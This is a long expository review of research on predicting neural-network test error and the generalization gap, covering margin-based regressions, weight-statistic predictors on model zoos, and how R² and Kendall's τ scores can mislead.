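# Predicting how well neural networks generalize, and whether the predictions explain anything

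## Test error, the generalization gap and ways of predicting them

Machine-learning researchers who study generalization use measurements of a trained neural network to try to predict how many mistakes it will make on new data. A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the program's outputs match a set of examples with known answers. Most of the research concerns image classification, in which the network receives a picture and outputs a class such as "dog" or "truck". Matching the training pictures is usually easy, but networks that match them equally well can differ widely in generalization, the ability to classify new pictures correctly too.

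No agreed theory accounts for these differences, so researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks, measure properties of each one, and fit a second model that predicts test results from those properties. Some of the predictions are very accurate, but whether they explain anything depends a good deal on how the researchers chose the networks.

### Two error rates and the gap between them

Training error is the share of training examples that a network misclassifies. Test error is the share it misclassifies among examples from the same source that it did not train on. The generalization gap is test error minus training error, which equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. A network with 2% training error and 12% test error has a gap of 10 percentage points.

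Test error measures performance only on new examples from the same source as the training examples. The standard theory assumes that both are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains. A network with a low test error may therefore still do badly on pictures from a different camera or a different country.

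A network can have a small generalization gap and still have a high test error. A program that answers "dog" to every picture in a ten-class problem has a gap of about zero and is wrong 90% of the time. In a milder example from a real experiment, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, produced some networks with small gaps by penalizing large weights so heavily that the networks fitted even their training data less well. The gap equals the test error when training error is zero. Otherwise the two can move in opposite directions, so it matters which one a study predicts.

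### Why the training loss is no guide

Training works by lowering a quantity called the training loss. In classification this is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can reach a very low training loss and still have a high test error.

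"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" trained the same networks, with the same settings, on two versions of the training set from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One version kept the true labels. The other replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". The random labels had no connection with the images, so learning them could not help a network classify new pictures. The results below are for a small version of Inception, which is a convolutional network (a type that scans an image with small learned filters), and a plain fully connected network with three hidden layers. Both were trained without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights.

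| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
| Fully connected | true | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| Fully connected | random | 100% | 10.48% | 89.52 |

Training accuracy is perfect in every row, and the training loss fell to zero or close to it. The generalization gap ranges from 14 to 90 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomized, while training error stayed at zero. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

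*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication five years later, turned the experiment into a general check on proposed measures of generalization. The check computes a quantity for a network trained on true labels and for one trained on random labels. If the two values are the same, the quantity cannot be a measure of generalization. Training loss fails this check, and so does the number of weights, since both networks have the same number.

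A quantity could pass this check by reliably detecting random labels, which nobody trains on in practice, and still be useless for comparing ordinary networks. Ordinary networks pose a weaker form of the same problem. In the two rows with true labels, both networks fitted the training set perfectly, but one made more than three times as many mistakes on new pictures. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, report differences of up to 20 points in test accuracy even between networks that shared an architecture (the arrangement and size of a network's layers) and had reached 100% training accuracy. The differences came from the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate (the size of each update) and the batch size (the number of examples behind each update).

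### What a labelled test set provides

Developers usually measure a network's test error by setting aside some labelled examples before training, running the finished network on them, and counting the mistakes. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) derives the standard error of the measured rate as √(e(1 − e)/m), where e is the true error rate and m is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples and 10% error, that is √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, so the measured rate will fall within 0.6 points of the true rate about 95% of the time. The 95% range is widest when the error rate is 50%, where it reaches one point either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

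The same formula can be used to estimate how many labelled examples a predictor can replace. At 10% error, a test set of 100 examples has a standard error of 3 points, so a predictor whose forecasts are typically off by 3 points is about as informative as 100 labelled examples. Saving that many labels matters little in image classification, where labels are plentiful, but it can matter a lot in medicine, where they may be scarce.

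A test set becomes less reliable with reuse. The calculation holds for one network that the developer chose without looking at the test set. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes two problems with reuse. If a developer scores 20 networks on one test set, and each score has a 5% chance of being misleading, at least one of the scores may mislead. And if the developer uses the last score to design the next network, the test examples have influenced the design, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

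### Reasons to want a predictor anyway

Measuring test error is easy and accurate, so predicting it instead needs a justification. One reason is that the network could have trained on the labelled examples in the test set, and losing them matters when data are scarce. Jiang and colleagues gave this as a motive for their 2020 contest. They also mentioned architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and chooses among them, and hoped that a suitable measure could be added to the training loss to push networks towards smaller generalization gaps.

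Another argument for prediction is that it can save computation. A predictor that uses only a network's weights avoids running the network on any data. A predictor that works partway through training can save more, because the developer can abandon weak networks early. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) is a recent attempt at this.

Both savings are easy to overstate. Fitting a predictor requires training a collection of networks, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which presents its own weight-based method, weighs that computation against the benefit. Fitting also requires a measured test result for every network in the collection, and therefore a labelled test set. So a trained predictor saves labels only if it keeps working on a new task that has no test set.

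The remaining reason to predict test error is insight, which is the main motive for many researchers. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that holding out some labelled data would probably give a very strong baseline for their task, and that predicting accuracy is only an indirect goal. They hoped to learn something about training and generalization from the structure of the weights. A test set can show that a network has generalized, but it doesn't explain why we should have expected it to.

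### Complexity measures and trained predictors

Two sorts of tool go by the name of predictor, and the evidence for them has to be read differently.

A complexity measure is a formula that takes one trained network and its training data and returns a number that should rise with the generalization gap. The sum of the squared weights is a simple example. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) allows such a measure to depend on the network, the optimizer and the training data, but not on any held-out examples. Some measures come from generalization bounds, which are theorems that cap the test error, and others come from observation. The formula does not use other networks' results. Its output usually has no natural unit, so it can rank networks but cannot by itself predict a specific test error, such as 12%.

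A trained predictor does give such a figure, because it has been through a training process of its own. The steps are much the same in every study, and the 2018 work of Jiang and colleagues is a convenient illustration:

1. Train a model population. They trained 216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three widths, three strengths of each of two regularization methods, and two techniques switched on or off, and they trained each combination twice.
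2. Measure the outcome for each network, here the generalization gap, and compute a list of features. Theirs was a list of 20 numbers that summarize how far the training examples lie from the point where the predicted class changes.
3. Fit a regression. With features x₁ to x₂₀, the predicted gap is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₀x₂₀ + b, and the computer picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. (They mostly used the logarithms of the features.)
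4. Freeze the coefficients and apply them to networks that played no part in the fit. They held out a tenth of the population, fitted on the remainder, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

Later studies follow the same steps on a larger scale. Unterthiner and colleagues published a collection, or model zoo, of 120,000 small networks, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) catalogues many other zoos. Later studies also often replace the linear formula with a neural network. Some methods take their features directly from the weights. Others, such as the one in *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026), feed chosen inputs, called probes, to the network being studied and record its responses.

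The two approaches overlap, since a complexity measure can be one of the features in a regression, but the distinction affects what a good result shows. A fixed formula that orders a thousand networks correctly has captured something about generalization, whereas a regression with 20 free coefficients may succeed partly because of peculiarities in the networks used to fit them. Jiang and colleagues made roughly this criticism in 2019 of the 2018 study, which had several of the same authors, because some of its measures contained parameters that had to be learned from the set of networks.

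### Scoring the predictions: R² and Kendall's τ

Researchers mostly report one of two scores. R² compares the predictor with someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their average)

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. It has no lower limit on networks that weren't used to fit the predictor, because predictions there can be much worse than guessing the average.

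Kendall's τ uses only the order. Take every pair of networks and check whether the predictor puts the two in the right order. Then

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 for unrelated rankings.

The same predictions can have a perfect τ and a very poor R². Suppose four networks have true gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, and a predictor gives 25, 30, 35 and 40. All six pairs are in the right order, so τ = 1. But each prediction is 20 points too high, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 400 = 1,600. The true gaps average 12.5, and their squared deviations from that average add up to only 125, so R² = 1 − 1,600/125 = −11.8.

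Which score matters depends on the use. A ranking is enough to pick the best of several networks, but deciding whether a network is good enough to deploy requires the actual figure. Unterthiner and colleagues turned to τ when they moved predictors between datasets, because some datasets are harder than others and the predictions shifted up or down together, much as in the example.

R² also depends on how varied the population of networks is, so comparing it between studies can mislead. Suppose a predictor of the generalization gap is typically off by 3 points. If the gaps in the population have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 1 − 9/400, or about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 4 points, R² is 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44, even though the predictor is equally accurate. Other things being equal, including some very bad networks in the population raises R².

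### How new the held-out networks are

Every serious study tests its predictor on networks outside the fit, but "outside" can mean very different things.

At the lowest level, a held-out network differs from one used for fitting only in its random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. This is an easy test when the population also varies the training settings, because each held-out network may be nearly identical to one used for fitting. Unterthiner and colleagues raised this objection to the 2018 study, which trained each combination of settings two or three times and did not keep the repeats together when splitting the population. They found that the variance of the generalization gap in its data was around 10⁻⁵ among repeats and 10⁻³ across all networks, equivalent to standard deviations of roughly 0.3 and 3 percentage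 points. A predictor that only recognized the settings would therefore score very well.

The test becomes hard when the networks in the population differ only in their seed. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticizes one published model zoo for this, because with all settings fixed, predicting a property from the weights means predicting seed noise. Differences of 0.3 points are also about as large as the sampling error of a 10,000-example test set, so some of the variation the predictor is supposed to predict may be measurement error.

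A harder test is to make predictions for networks trained with new settings. Unterthiner and colleagues drew settings at random and used each combination once, so no held-out network had the same settings as another network. The settings still came from the same ranges, so the predictor had to interpolate between known cases rather than extrapolate beyond them.

Predicting how well a network with a new architecture generalizes is harder, and some predictors can't do it at all. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) points out that several methods that take weights as input accept only networks with the same number of layers and the same widths. Researchers can either reduce every network to a summary of fixed length or use a method that can process networks of varying shape.

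The relation between features and test error may change with the dataset, so a predictor fitted on networks that classify animals and vehicles may not work on networks that read house numbers. Jiang and colleagues considered robustness to changes of architecture and dataset the largest challenge in designing a measure, and built their contest around it. *Interfaces and Modules* cautions that performance predictions can be unreliable for architectures and data on which they haven't been evaluated, and recommends checking them on the intended task first.

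Hofmann and Mäder (2026) ran a demanding test of this kind in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*. They trained 1,560 small networks on 13 families of mathematical functions and tried to forecast each network's final test error partway through training. They left out one family at a time and fitted the forecasters on the other twelve. As a baseline, they used the network's current error on held-out data as the forecast of its final error. After 12 passes through the training data, out of as many as 240, their best forecaster had an average error of 0.474 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.680 for the baseline. After 48 passes the figures were 0.316 and 0.319. The fitted forecaster had lost almost all its advantage by then, which its own error alone would not have shown.

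### Forecasting, explaining, designing

Forecasting test error means estimating it without measuring it, whereas explaining it means identifying what in the data, the architecture and the training makes it high or low. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) observes that a test set gives a sharp estimate of the error but almost no theory to explain it. A third aim, designing better networks, requires knowing which changes to training will lower the error. Success at forecasting does not guarantee success at explanation or design, and some researchers suspect that it can hinder them.

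## Regression on how far training examples lie from the decision boundary

Jiang and colleagues built their 2018 predictor on margins, the distances from training examples to the decision boundary, which is the surface where the predicted class changes. The support vector machine, a classifier popular before neural networks displaced it, separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin, and statistical theory explains why a wide margin helps on new examples. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, points out that deep networks have no such theoretical foundation, but the intuition still applies. If a tiny change to a training picture changes the prediction from "dog" to "truck", a new picture of a similar dog may well fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

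### From class scores to twenty numbers

The distance to a flat boundary has an exact formula. A deep network's boundary is curved, and computing the exact distance to it is intractable, so Jiang and colleagues used an approximation. A classification network gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The approximation takes the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and divides it by the rate at which this difference changes as the input moves (the norm, or length, of its gradient):

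distance ≈ (correct score − best rival score) / (gradient norm of that difference)

The result estimates how far the input must move before the two scores tie. The estimate would be exact if the difference between the scores kept changing at the same rate all the way to the boundary.

The formula also works inside the network. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. The remaining layers act as a classifier that takes this representation as input, so the representation also has a distance from a decision boundary.

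These inner distances are flawed because they depend on the scale of the weights. In many networks, one can multiply a layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any prediction, yet every distance measured between the two layers grows tenfold. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues computed the variance of each number in the representation across the training examples, added up the variances to get what they call the total variation, and divided every distance by its square root.

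Suppose the score difference is 2, the gradient norm is 4 and the total variation is 25. The distance is 2/4 = 0.5, and the normalized distance is 0.5/√25 = 0.1. If we scale the layer up tenfold, the score difference is still 2, but the representation has to move ten times as far to change the scores by the same amount. The gradient norm therefore drops to 0.4, and the distance rises to 5. The total variation is a sum of squares, so it rises a hundredfold to 2,500. The normalized distance is 5/√2,500 = 5/50 = 0.1, as before.

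Each correctly classified training example now has one normalized distance per layer. Jiang and colleagues left out misclassified examples because their distances are negative and have no logarithm. To condense tens of thousands of distances, they kept five numbers for each layer: the median, the lower and upper quartiles, and two "fences" that mark the ends of the distribution once outliers are excluded. They did this at the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers, so a network of any depth yields 20 numbers. The regression uses the logarithms of these numbers, which amounts to multiplying margins together rather than adding them.

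### Results on three populations

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three populations of networks, which they later released as the DEMOGEN dataset. One consists of nine-layer convolutional networks. The other two consist of 32-layer ResNets, which have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The R² values are cross-validated, meaning averaged over the ten splits.

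| Population | Networks | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 60–90.5% | 1–35 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 83–93.5% | 6–13.5 | 0.81 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 12–73% | 1–75 | 0.96 |

R² is highest in the population with the widest range of generalization gaps and lowest in the one with the narrowest. Because a wider range raises R² even when the prediction errors stay the same size, the difference between 0.81 and 0.96 is weak evidence that the method works better on one kind of network than another.

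Jiang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. The cross-validated R² for each version was as follows.

| Version of the predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| No normalization | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| No logarithm | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Statistical moments instead of quartiles | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
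| Best four of the 20 numbers | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Input layer only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Normalization and the logarithm each help a little. Including margins at the hidden layers helps much more, at least for the CIFAR-10 ResNets, where margins at the input predict almost nothing and no single layer gives an R² above 0.33. The best single layer is the last of the three hidden layers in both CIFAR-10 populations, but the earliest in the CIFAR-100 population, where it gives an R² of 0.94 and the last gives only 0.53.

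Jiang and colleagues mainly compared their results with those from a margin used in a theoretical bound by Bartlett and colleagues (2017), who measured it at the network's output and divided it by a measure of the network's complexity. Five summary numbers from that margin gave an R² of 0.70 on the convolutional networks, compared with the 0.88 that Jiang and colleagues got from their best four. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not quite fair, because the bound was designed to give a guaranteed upper limit on the error rather than an estimate of it.

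### Near-twins on both sides of the split

Unterthiner and colleagues objected that networks differing only in their random seed could end up in both the fitted and held-out sets, which makes the DEMOGEN scores look less impressive. When a random tenth of the networks is held out, each held-out convolutional network has one counterpart that differs only in its seed, and that counterpart is in the fitted set about 90% of the time. Each held-out ResNet has two such counterparts, and at least one is in the fitted set about 99% of the time.

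Based on the variances that Unterthiner and colleagues reported, a predictor that simply returned the generalization gap of each network's twin could reach an R² of about 0.99.

The 2018 predictor can't have worked entirely this way, because its 20 coefficients and constant are too few to store a separate answer for each of the 72 or 108 combinations of settings. It might still have used a milder shortcut. Each setting took only two or three values. If a network's margins depend on whether it was trained with, say, data augmentation (randomly cropped, flipped and shifted copies of the training pictures), the regression could add up the usual effects of the settings without capturing anything more general. Repeated combinations of settings in the data used for the fit would make this easier, but it could happen without them.

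The direct check is to hold out whole combinations of settings. Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019) did this in *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, using a different and much larger population of networks.

### Thousands of small networks on spiral data

Yak and colleagues trained networks on a toy problem in which red and blue points lie along two intertwined spirals and the network must predict a point's color from its two coordinates. They made 27 variations of the dataset by changing the number of loops, the amount of noise and the number of training points (50, 100 or 200), and generated each variation with five random seeds. On each of these 135 datasets, they trained networks with 100 combinations of settings. They discarded runs that diverged, which left up to 13,500 networks. The networks were tiny, with one to four hidden layers of 4 to 16 units.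 They tested each network on a million points, so measurement error in the generalization gap was negligible.

The features were again five numbers summarizing the normalized margins at each layer. Since the networks differed in depth, Yak and colleagues either summed these numbers over all layers or fed them layer by layer to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. They used the sums as inputs to a linear regression and to an ordinary feed-forward network. The table gives R² for the generalization gap.

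| Predictor and held-out networks | Linear | Feed-forward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor per dataset variation, new data seed | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| One predictor per dataset variation, new settings | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| One predictor for all, new data seed | 0.390 | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| One predictor for all, new settings | 0.384 | 0.487 | 0.527 |
| One predictor for all, new dataset | 0.338 | 0.464 | 0.555 |

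The top two rows address the objection about seeds. With a new data seed, every held-out network shares its settings with networks used to fit the predictor, and Unterthiner and colleagues suspected that the predictor exploits this similarity. The linear predictor does just as well on networks with new settings, so on spiral data a margin-based predictor can be accurate without having been fitted to networks with the same settings.

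That is a good answer for the spiral networks but only a partial one for DEMOGEN. The new settings still came from the same ranges as the old ones. A result on two-dimensional points also can't show how much the repeats helped with 32-layer networks and photographs.

The R² scores of around 0.96 are also somewhat inflated, because Yak and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each variation, then pooled all the predictions before computing the score. Some spirals are harder than others, so a predictor that always guessed the average gap for its own variation would have scored above zero on the pooled data. Their average error, about 2 percentage points, is easier to interpret and still good.

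Accuracy falls sharply when one predictor has to cover every variation, even if it has seen all of them. The best R² drops from 0.965 to 0.584. Testing on unseen variations lowers it only slightly further, so the difficulty seems to be that the relation between margins and the gap changes from one dataset to another. Yak and colleagues' explanation is that loosely coiled spirals leave more room between the colors, so networks trained on them tend to have larger margins at the input. On unseen variations, which were still spirals, the recurrent predictor was off by 5.6 points on average. If the test error is 20%, counting the mistakes on about 30 labelled examples gives an estimate of similar quality.

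The study also shows how R² can mislead. When Yak and colleagues predicted test accuracy instead of the gap, the recurrent predictor's R² on unseen datasets rose from 0.555 to 0.802, but its average error grew from 5.6 to 6.6 points. R² rose despite the larger error because test accuracy varied more than the gap did.

### A rerun on eight other sets of networks

Mouton repeated the 2018 method on eight sets of image classifiers that Jiang and others had trained for their 2020 contest. For each set, he fitted a regression on two thirds of the networks, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 15 splits. The table gives the results for hidden-layer margins, once with all five summary numbers per layer and once with only the upper quartile and upper fence.

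| Training data | Networks fitted / held out | R², five numbers per layer | R², two numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 / 32 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| House numbers | 36 / 18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 64 / 32 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 42 / 22 | −0.85 | 0.63 |
| Flowers | 64 / 32 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Pets | 32 / 16 | −0.27 | 0.38 |
| Fashion items | 42 / 22 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
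| CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 21 / 11 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

(CINIC-10 is a larger relative of CIFAR-10. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values during training.)

The original success held up on three sets of networks. The negative scores in the middle of the table come mostly from overfitting, because the regression used up to 15 features and a few dozen networks. In the smallest set, which had 21 networks, adding the input layer raised the number of features to 20, and the average R² fell to about −2,215. Using fewer features fixed most of the problem, but Mouton made that change after seeing the failures on the same networks.

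Results for pets and fashion items stayed poor even then. Mouton suspects that the networks in those sets differ too little in test accuracy, which by itself lowers R². This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the method does worst at telling apart networks of similar quality, which is what developers usually need to do.

### What the coefficients reveal

If wide margins are the reason some networks generalize better, the fitted coefficients should be mostly negative and roughly the same in each population. A negative coefficient means that larger margins go with a smaller predicted generalization gap.

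The coefficients that Jiang and colleagues published look nothing like this. For example, the coefficient for the upper quartile at the second of the three hidden layers is −3.79 for the convolutional networks, −2.80 for the CIFAR-10 ResNets and +11.6 for the CIFAR-100 ResNets. Only 6 of the 20 coefficients keep the same sign in all three populations, and choosing the signs by coin flip would give 5 on average.

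A regression can predict well with coefficients like these because the five numbers at a layer are strongly correlated. Many different sets of coefficients then give nearly the same predictions, and small peculiarities of the population determine which set fits best. At the earliest hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 ResNets, the coefficients run from −14.3 to +9.95 and largely cancel, leaving a sum of about +0.2. The sum gives the effect of enlarging all the margins at that layer by the same factor while the other layers stay fixed. Since it is positive, wider margins there raise the predicted gap, contrary to the intuition behind the method. I would not conclude from this that wide margins do harm, because we can't infer what margins do from these coefficients.

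<br>

Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that one set of coefficients can work for several populations. A regression fitted to both CIFAR-10 populations had a cross-validated R² of 0.88, one fitted to both ResNet populations had 0.95, and one fitted to all three had 0.93. But each regression was tested only on populations it was also fitted to, so none had to predict the gap for an unfamiliar architecture or dataset.

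Mouton's thesis gives another reason to doubt that the predictions succeed because of distance itself. If they did, measuring distance more accurately should improve them. Mouton replaced the approximation with a search that moves step by step to an actual point on the boundary, and found that the approximation was sometimes much too large or much too small. Yet when Mouton ranked networks by their average margin at the first hidden layer, with no regression, the mean Kendall's τ over the eight sets rose only from 0.51 with the approximation to between 0.52 and 0.53 with the search.

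### Which distances matter

The direction of the nearest boundary may matter more than the exact distance to it. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) observe in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real pictures never vary. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the border pixels are black in every training picture. Brightening those pixels may change a network's answer, but that has little bearing on how the network will classify new digits.

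They therefore searched for the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. On the same eight sets of networks, the average τ was 0.66 for this constrained margin, 0.51 for the margin at the first hidden layer and 0.24 for the ordinary margin at the input. The constrained margin has no coefficients fitted to other networks, so its success is harder to attribute to peculiarities of the networks studied.

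It did worse than ordinary input margins on the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalization (τ of 0.23 versus 0.36). The relation between margin and accuracy also differed between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six. Still, the result suggests why hidden layers predict better than the input. They may already have filtered out many of the irrelevant directions. Mouton's thesis lists the advantage of hidden layers as a subject for future work.

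### Whether widening the margins helps

Jiang and colleagues ended their study by asking which theoretical properties of hidden-layer margins carry the information about generalization, whether margins could lead to better theoretical bounds, and whether the findings could help improve networks.

Some later work on bounds concerns quantum neural networks, which classify data with adjustable quantum circuits. Hur and Park (2024), in *Understanding Generalization in Quantum Machine Learning with Margins*, proved that, with high probability, such a network's error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below some threshold, plus a term that shrinks as the threshold rises. The margin here is a difference between class probabilities, not a distance. In their experiments on circuits with one to nine layers, the generalization gap was largest at five layers. The inverse of the median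 margin also peaked there, whereas the number of parameters that changed substantially in training kept rising with depth. This is modest evidence, since they compared only a handful of circuits. Ryu, Hur and Park (2026), in *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding*, extended the bound to ordinary data encoded as quantum states.

Recent results for conventional networks are less favorable. In *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained networks under more than 10,000 combinations of settings and found that many measures based on margins and weight sizes, used without fitting, correlated negatively with the generalization gap.

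Testing whether wider margins improve a network requires widening them and seeing whether test accuracy rises. Mouton describes an early attempt by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), three of whom also worked on the 2018 predictor. They added a penalty for small margins to the training loss. The margins grew, and the networks were more robust to mislabelled training examples, but test accuracy did not improve significantly when the labels were correct. Elsayed and colleagues did not normalize the margins, so some of the growth may have been only rescaling.

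*Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018) describes another case where wider margins may not help. When a network is far more flexible than the data require, training can keep widening the margins of the training examples while the margins of test examples change differently, so training margins no longer predict test error.

A more recent intervention had a clearer effect. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from a training example in a chosen direction before the predicted class changes, and calls the points along the way the example's ray coverage. The experiment added a second term to the training loss, computed on altered copies of the training images. This term rewarded correct answers on the copies to expand coverage, or confident wrong answers to restrict it. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

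| Network and data | Training | Test accuracy | Ray coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | ordinary | 87.4% | 78.3% |
| | expanded | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| | restricted | 75.2% | 60.7% |
| Convolutional, fashion items | ordinary | 85.3% | 73.8% |
| | expanded | 86.4% | 74.3% |
| | restricted | 77.9% | 54.3% |

*Neural Expansion* presents these results as evidence that ray coverage has a causal role. The results are consistent with that, but the intervention changed more than the margins. Rewarding wrong answers on pictures close to the training examples trains the network to make mistakes, which would probably lower test accuracy whether or not coverage matters. Rewarding correct answers on altered copies is a form of data augmentation, which often improves accuracy on its own. On the fashion items, expansion raised accuracy by 1.1 points, while coverage rose by only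 half a point, which is within the variation between seeds.

The same work found high coverage for both correctly classified and misclassified test pictures. A misclassified picture often lies within the coverage of training examples from the wrong class. Coverage may therefore help explain which class a network assigns to a picture, but a network that generalizes well must also assign the right class.

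## Predicting accuracy from a network's weights alone

A margin is measured from a training example, so a margin-based predictor requires running the network on the training data. Unterthiner and colleagues instead predicted a network's test accuracy from its weights alone, and their predictions were remarkably accurate on small networks. Later work has extended the approach to networks thousands of times larger. It is less clear how much these predictions have to do with generalization, because the weights also show whether training worked at all.

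### The Small CNN Zoo

Unterthiner and colleagues' Small CNN Zoo contains about 120,000 convolutional networks, some 30,000 for each of four datasets: handwritten digits, fashion items, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They converted the color pictures to grayscale so that they could use the same architecture for all four datasets. Each network has three convolutional layers of 16 filters each and a final layer that produces the ten class scores. It has 4,970 weights, including the biases, which are constants that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs.

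Each network had its own random combination of settings, including the optimizer, the learning rate, the spread of the starting weights and the share of the training examples it received. Every network trained for 86 passes through its data, whether or not it had converged.

Many of the resulting networks perform poorly. The best ones reach 56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on house numbers. On three of the datasets, the most common accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. This mix of failed and successful networks makes a high R² easier to reach.

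Unterthiner and colleagues fitted the predictors on about half of each collection and tested them on the other half. The most accurate kind was usually gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. These trees predicted best from a short summary of the weights. The summary contained seven statistics, computed separately for the biases and the other weights in each of the four layers: the mean, variance, minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. This gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network.

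| Input to the predictor | Numbers per network | R² on CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics for each layer's weights and biases | 56 | 0.984 |
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Last layer's weights and biases | 170 | 0.969 |
| Seven statistics for the last layer only | 14 | 0.941 |
| Training settings | 7 | 0.934 |
| Seven statistics of all weights together | 7 | 0.914 |
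| Learning rate | 1 | 0.015 |

The 56 summary statistics predict accuracy better than the full list of weights, even though they are computed from those weights. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the trees cannot sort thousands of numbers to find the quartiles, and that fitting is easier with fewer inputs. The relation between the statistics and accuracy is far from linear, since a nearly linear formula using the same statistics reached an R² of only 0.727. On the other three datasets, the trees reached an R² between 0.986 and 0.993.

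The training settings, which a developer knows before training starts, already account for 93.4% of the variation in accuracy. The weight statistics reduce the unexplained variation from 6.6% to 1.6%. This is a large improvement, but most of what the statistics predict can also be predicted from the settings.

### The search for a readable rule

Unterthiner and colleagues found no clear and consistent signal behind the predictions, although a simple rule might exist, since so few numbers suffice. They looked for one by checking which features the trees relied on, trying a linear method that discards weak features, and testing features one by one.

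They then inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand and noticed that accuracy often rises with the range of the biases (the largest minus the smallest) in the first and last layers. The pattern was clearest for Adam and RMSProp, two optimizers that adapt the size of the update to each weight. Networks trained with these optimizers fell into two groups, one with good accuracy and one with accuracy close to guessing. The largest bias in the last layer was above 0.1 in every network in the good group and below 0.1 in every network in the poor group.

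All biases in the zoo started at zero, so a network whose biases are still close to zero after 86 passes probably never trained properly. The cut-off would then detect failed training, which is useful but doesn't explain why some networks generalize better than others. Moving a trained network's biases further from zero would hardly improve it. Unterthiner and colleagues called such signs "symptoms", left their cause to future work, and claimed no particular significance for this pattern.

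### Transfer to other datasets and to ResNets

A predictor that captures something general should also work on networks trained for another task. Unterthiner and colleagues fitted the trees to the 56 statistics of networks trained on one dataset, then applied them unchanged to the other three collections. The table gives Kendall's τ.

| Fitted on networks for | Digits | Fashion items | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
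|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion items | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| House numbers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

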